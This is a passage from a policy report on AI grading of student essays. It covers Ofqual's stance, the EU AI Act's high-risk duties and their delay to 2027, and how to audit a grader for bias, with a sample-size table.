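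The paper leaves open how much human involvement is sufficient. People might re-mark all the work, re-mark part of it, or only monitor the statistics. Williamson cites a legal argument that a system is the real decision-maker if a person approves its decisions without properly checking them. By that standard, a teacher who approves 200 suggested marks in ten minutes would formally satisfy the rule, but the system would be making the decisions.

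It is also hard to test a grader in advance on English exams. Exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try out the questions beforehand, so there are usually no student answers to test a model on. Most students write by hand, so a program would first have to transcribe their work. This would probably put students with unusual handwriting, including some disabled students, at greater risk of transcription errors.

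Ofqual encourages research on AI for quality assurance, where a model looks for mistakes in human marking. This limits the harm a biased model can do, since a person has already marked the work. But a model that marks group B too harshly would flag more of that group's marks as too generous. If supervisors then adjusted those marks towards the model's, students in group B would lose points that the first examiner had rightly given.

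Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, had told MPs in January that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSE and A-level papers, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports.

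### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Companies may sell these systems and schools may use them, but both must meet certain conditions. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on a system's intended purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification.

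The Act makes an exception for some tools with a minor role. Its example is a program that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from that teacher's usual pattern. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

The company that supplies a high-risk grader must manage its risks, examine the training and test data for bias, test its accuracy and document how it works. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. A school that uses the grader must:

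- follow the supplier's instructions and give oversight to competent, trained people
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- tell students that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

Public schools must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A student can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. A school that makes a general chatbot its official grader could also take on the provider's duties, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new high-risk purpose as its provider.

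These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Suppliers that follow a published standard can presume that they comply with the duties it covers, so until the rest appear it will be less clear how much bias testing is enough.

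The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes audits easier by letting schools as well as suppliers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or disability, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. The amendment also weakened another duty on organisations, which now need only take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

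### What a useful audit would contain

An audit before use should start with work by the school's own students on the kind of task the model will mark. Two people mark each piece independently, without seeing the students' names or the model's marks. The auditor then compares the average, spread and ranking of the model's marks with those of the human marks, and calculates the model's signed errors for each group, both overall and among students with the same human mark.

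Audits need to check how a model ranks student work as well as its average mark. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models on 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Giving the models marked examples brought their average mark close to the human one, but their ranking of the scripts had almost no relation to the human ranking. These models would have passed an audit that checked only averages. They ranked answers to structured physics questions fairly well, so passing an audit on one type of task is little evidence that a model will grade another type well.

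The auditor should also submit edited copies of the same work, with names swapped, standard grammar changed to dialect, or nonsense phrases added. People should also mark the copies whose language was changed. Before seeing the results, the school should decide how large a gap would stop it from using the grader.

Once marking starts, the school needs to record the model version and the prompt, and to re-mark its anchor essays after every update. Human markers should continue to mark a random sample of work blind. Comparing referrals and successful appeals by group takes little work, because the school already has the records. If the checks reveal a fault, somebody must have the authority to withdraw marks that students have already received.

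The hardest part is finding enough students. The table shows how many essays people would have to mark to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, assuming the differences between human and model marks have a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

| Gap in points | Total essays, half from each group | Total essays in a random sample, one in ten from the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 620 |
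| 0.2 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 5,600 |

With a standard deviation of one point, a teacher with a class of 30 students, six of them in the smaller group, could reliably detect only a gap of about a full point. Even a large school could not reliably detect a gap of 0.1 points. An audit that reports no significant difference should therefore state the largest gap it could have missed.

The right-hand column also shows that when students' groups are not known in advance, a random sample needs nearly three times as many essays. Many schools lack records of first language, ethnicity or disability, or may not use them for this purpose. One solution is to keep the group records away from the markers and have someone else link them to the marks afterwards.

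Exam boards and software companies are better placed to run these audits than individual schools. England's awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. A company whose grader serves hundreds of schools could combine their results, but only if the schools use the same model version, prompt and rubric.

A school without group data can still check for some kinds of bias. It can test the model with edited copies, which require no information about real students. It can also have people score the language and content of a sample separately, as the study of physics answers in Hamburg did, and check whether the model underrates content when the language is weak. This would reveal a likely source of unfairness to second-language writers without identifying any of them, but it would miss bias triggered by other features of their work.
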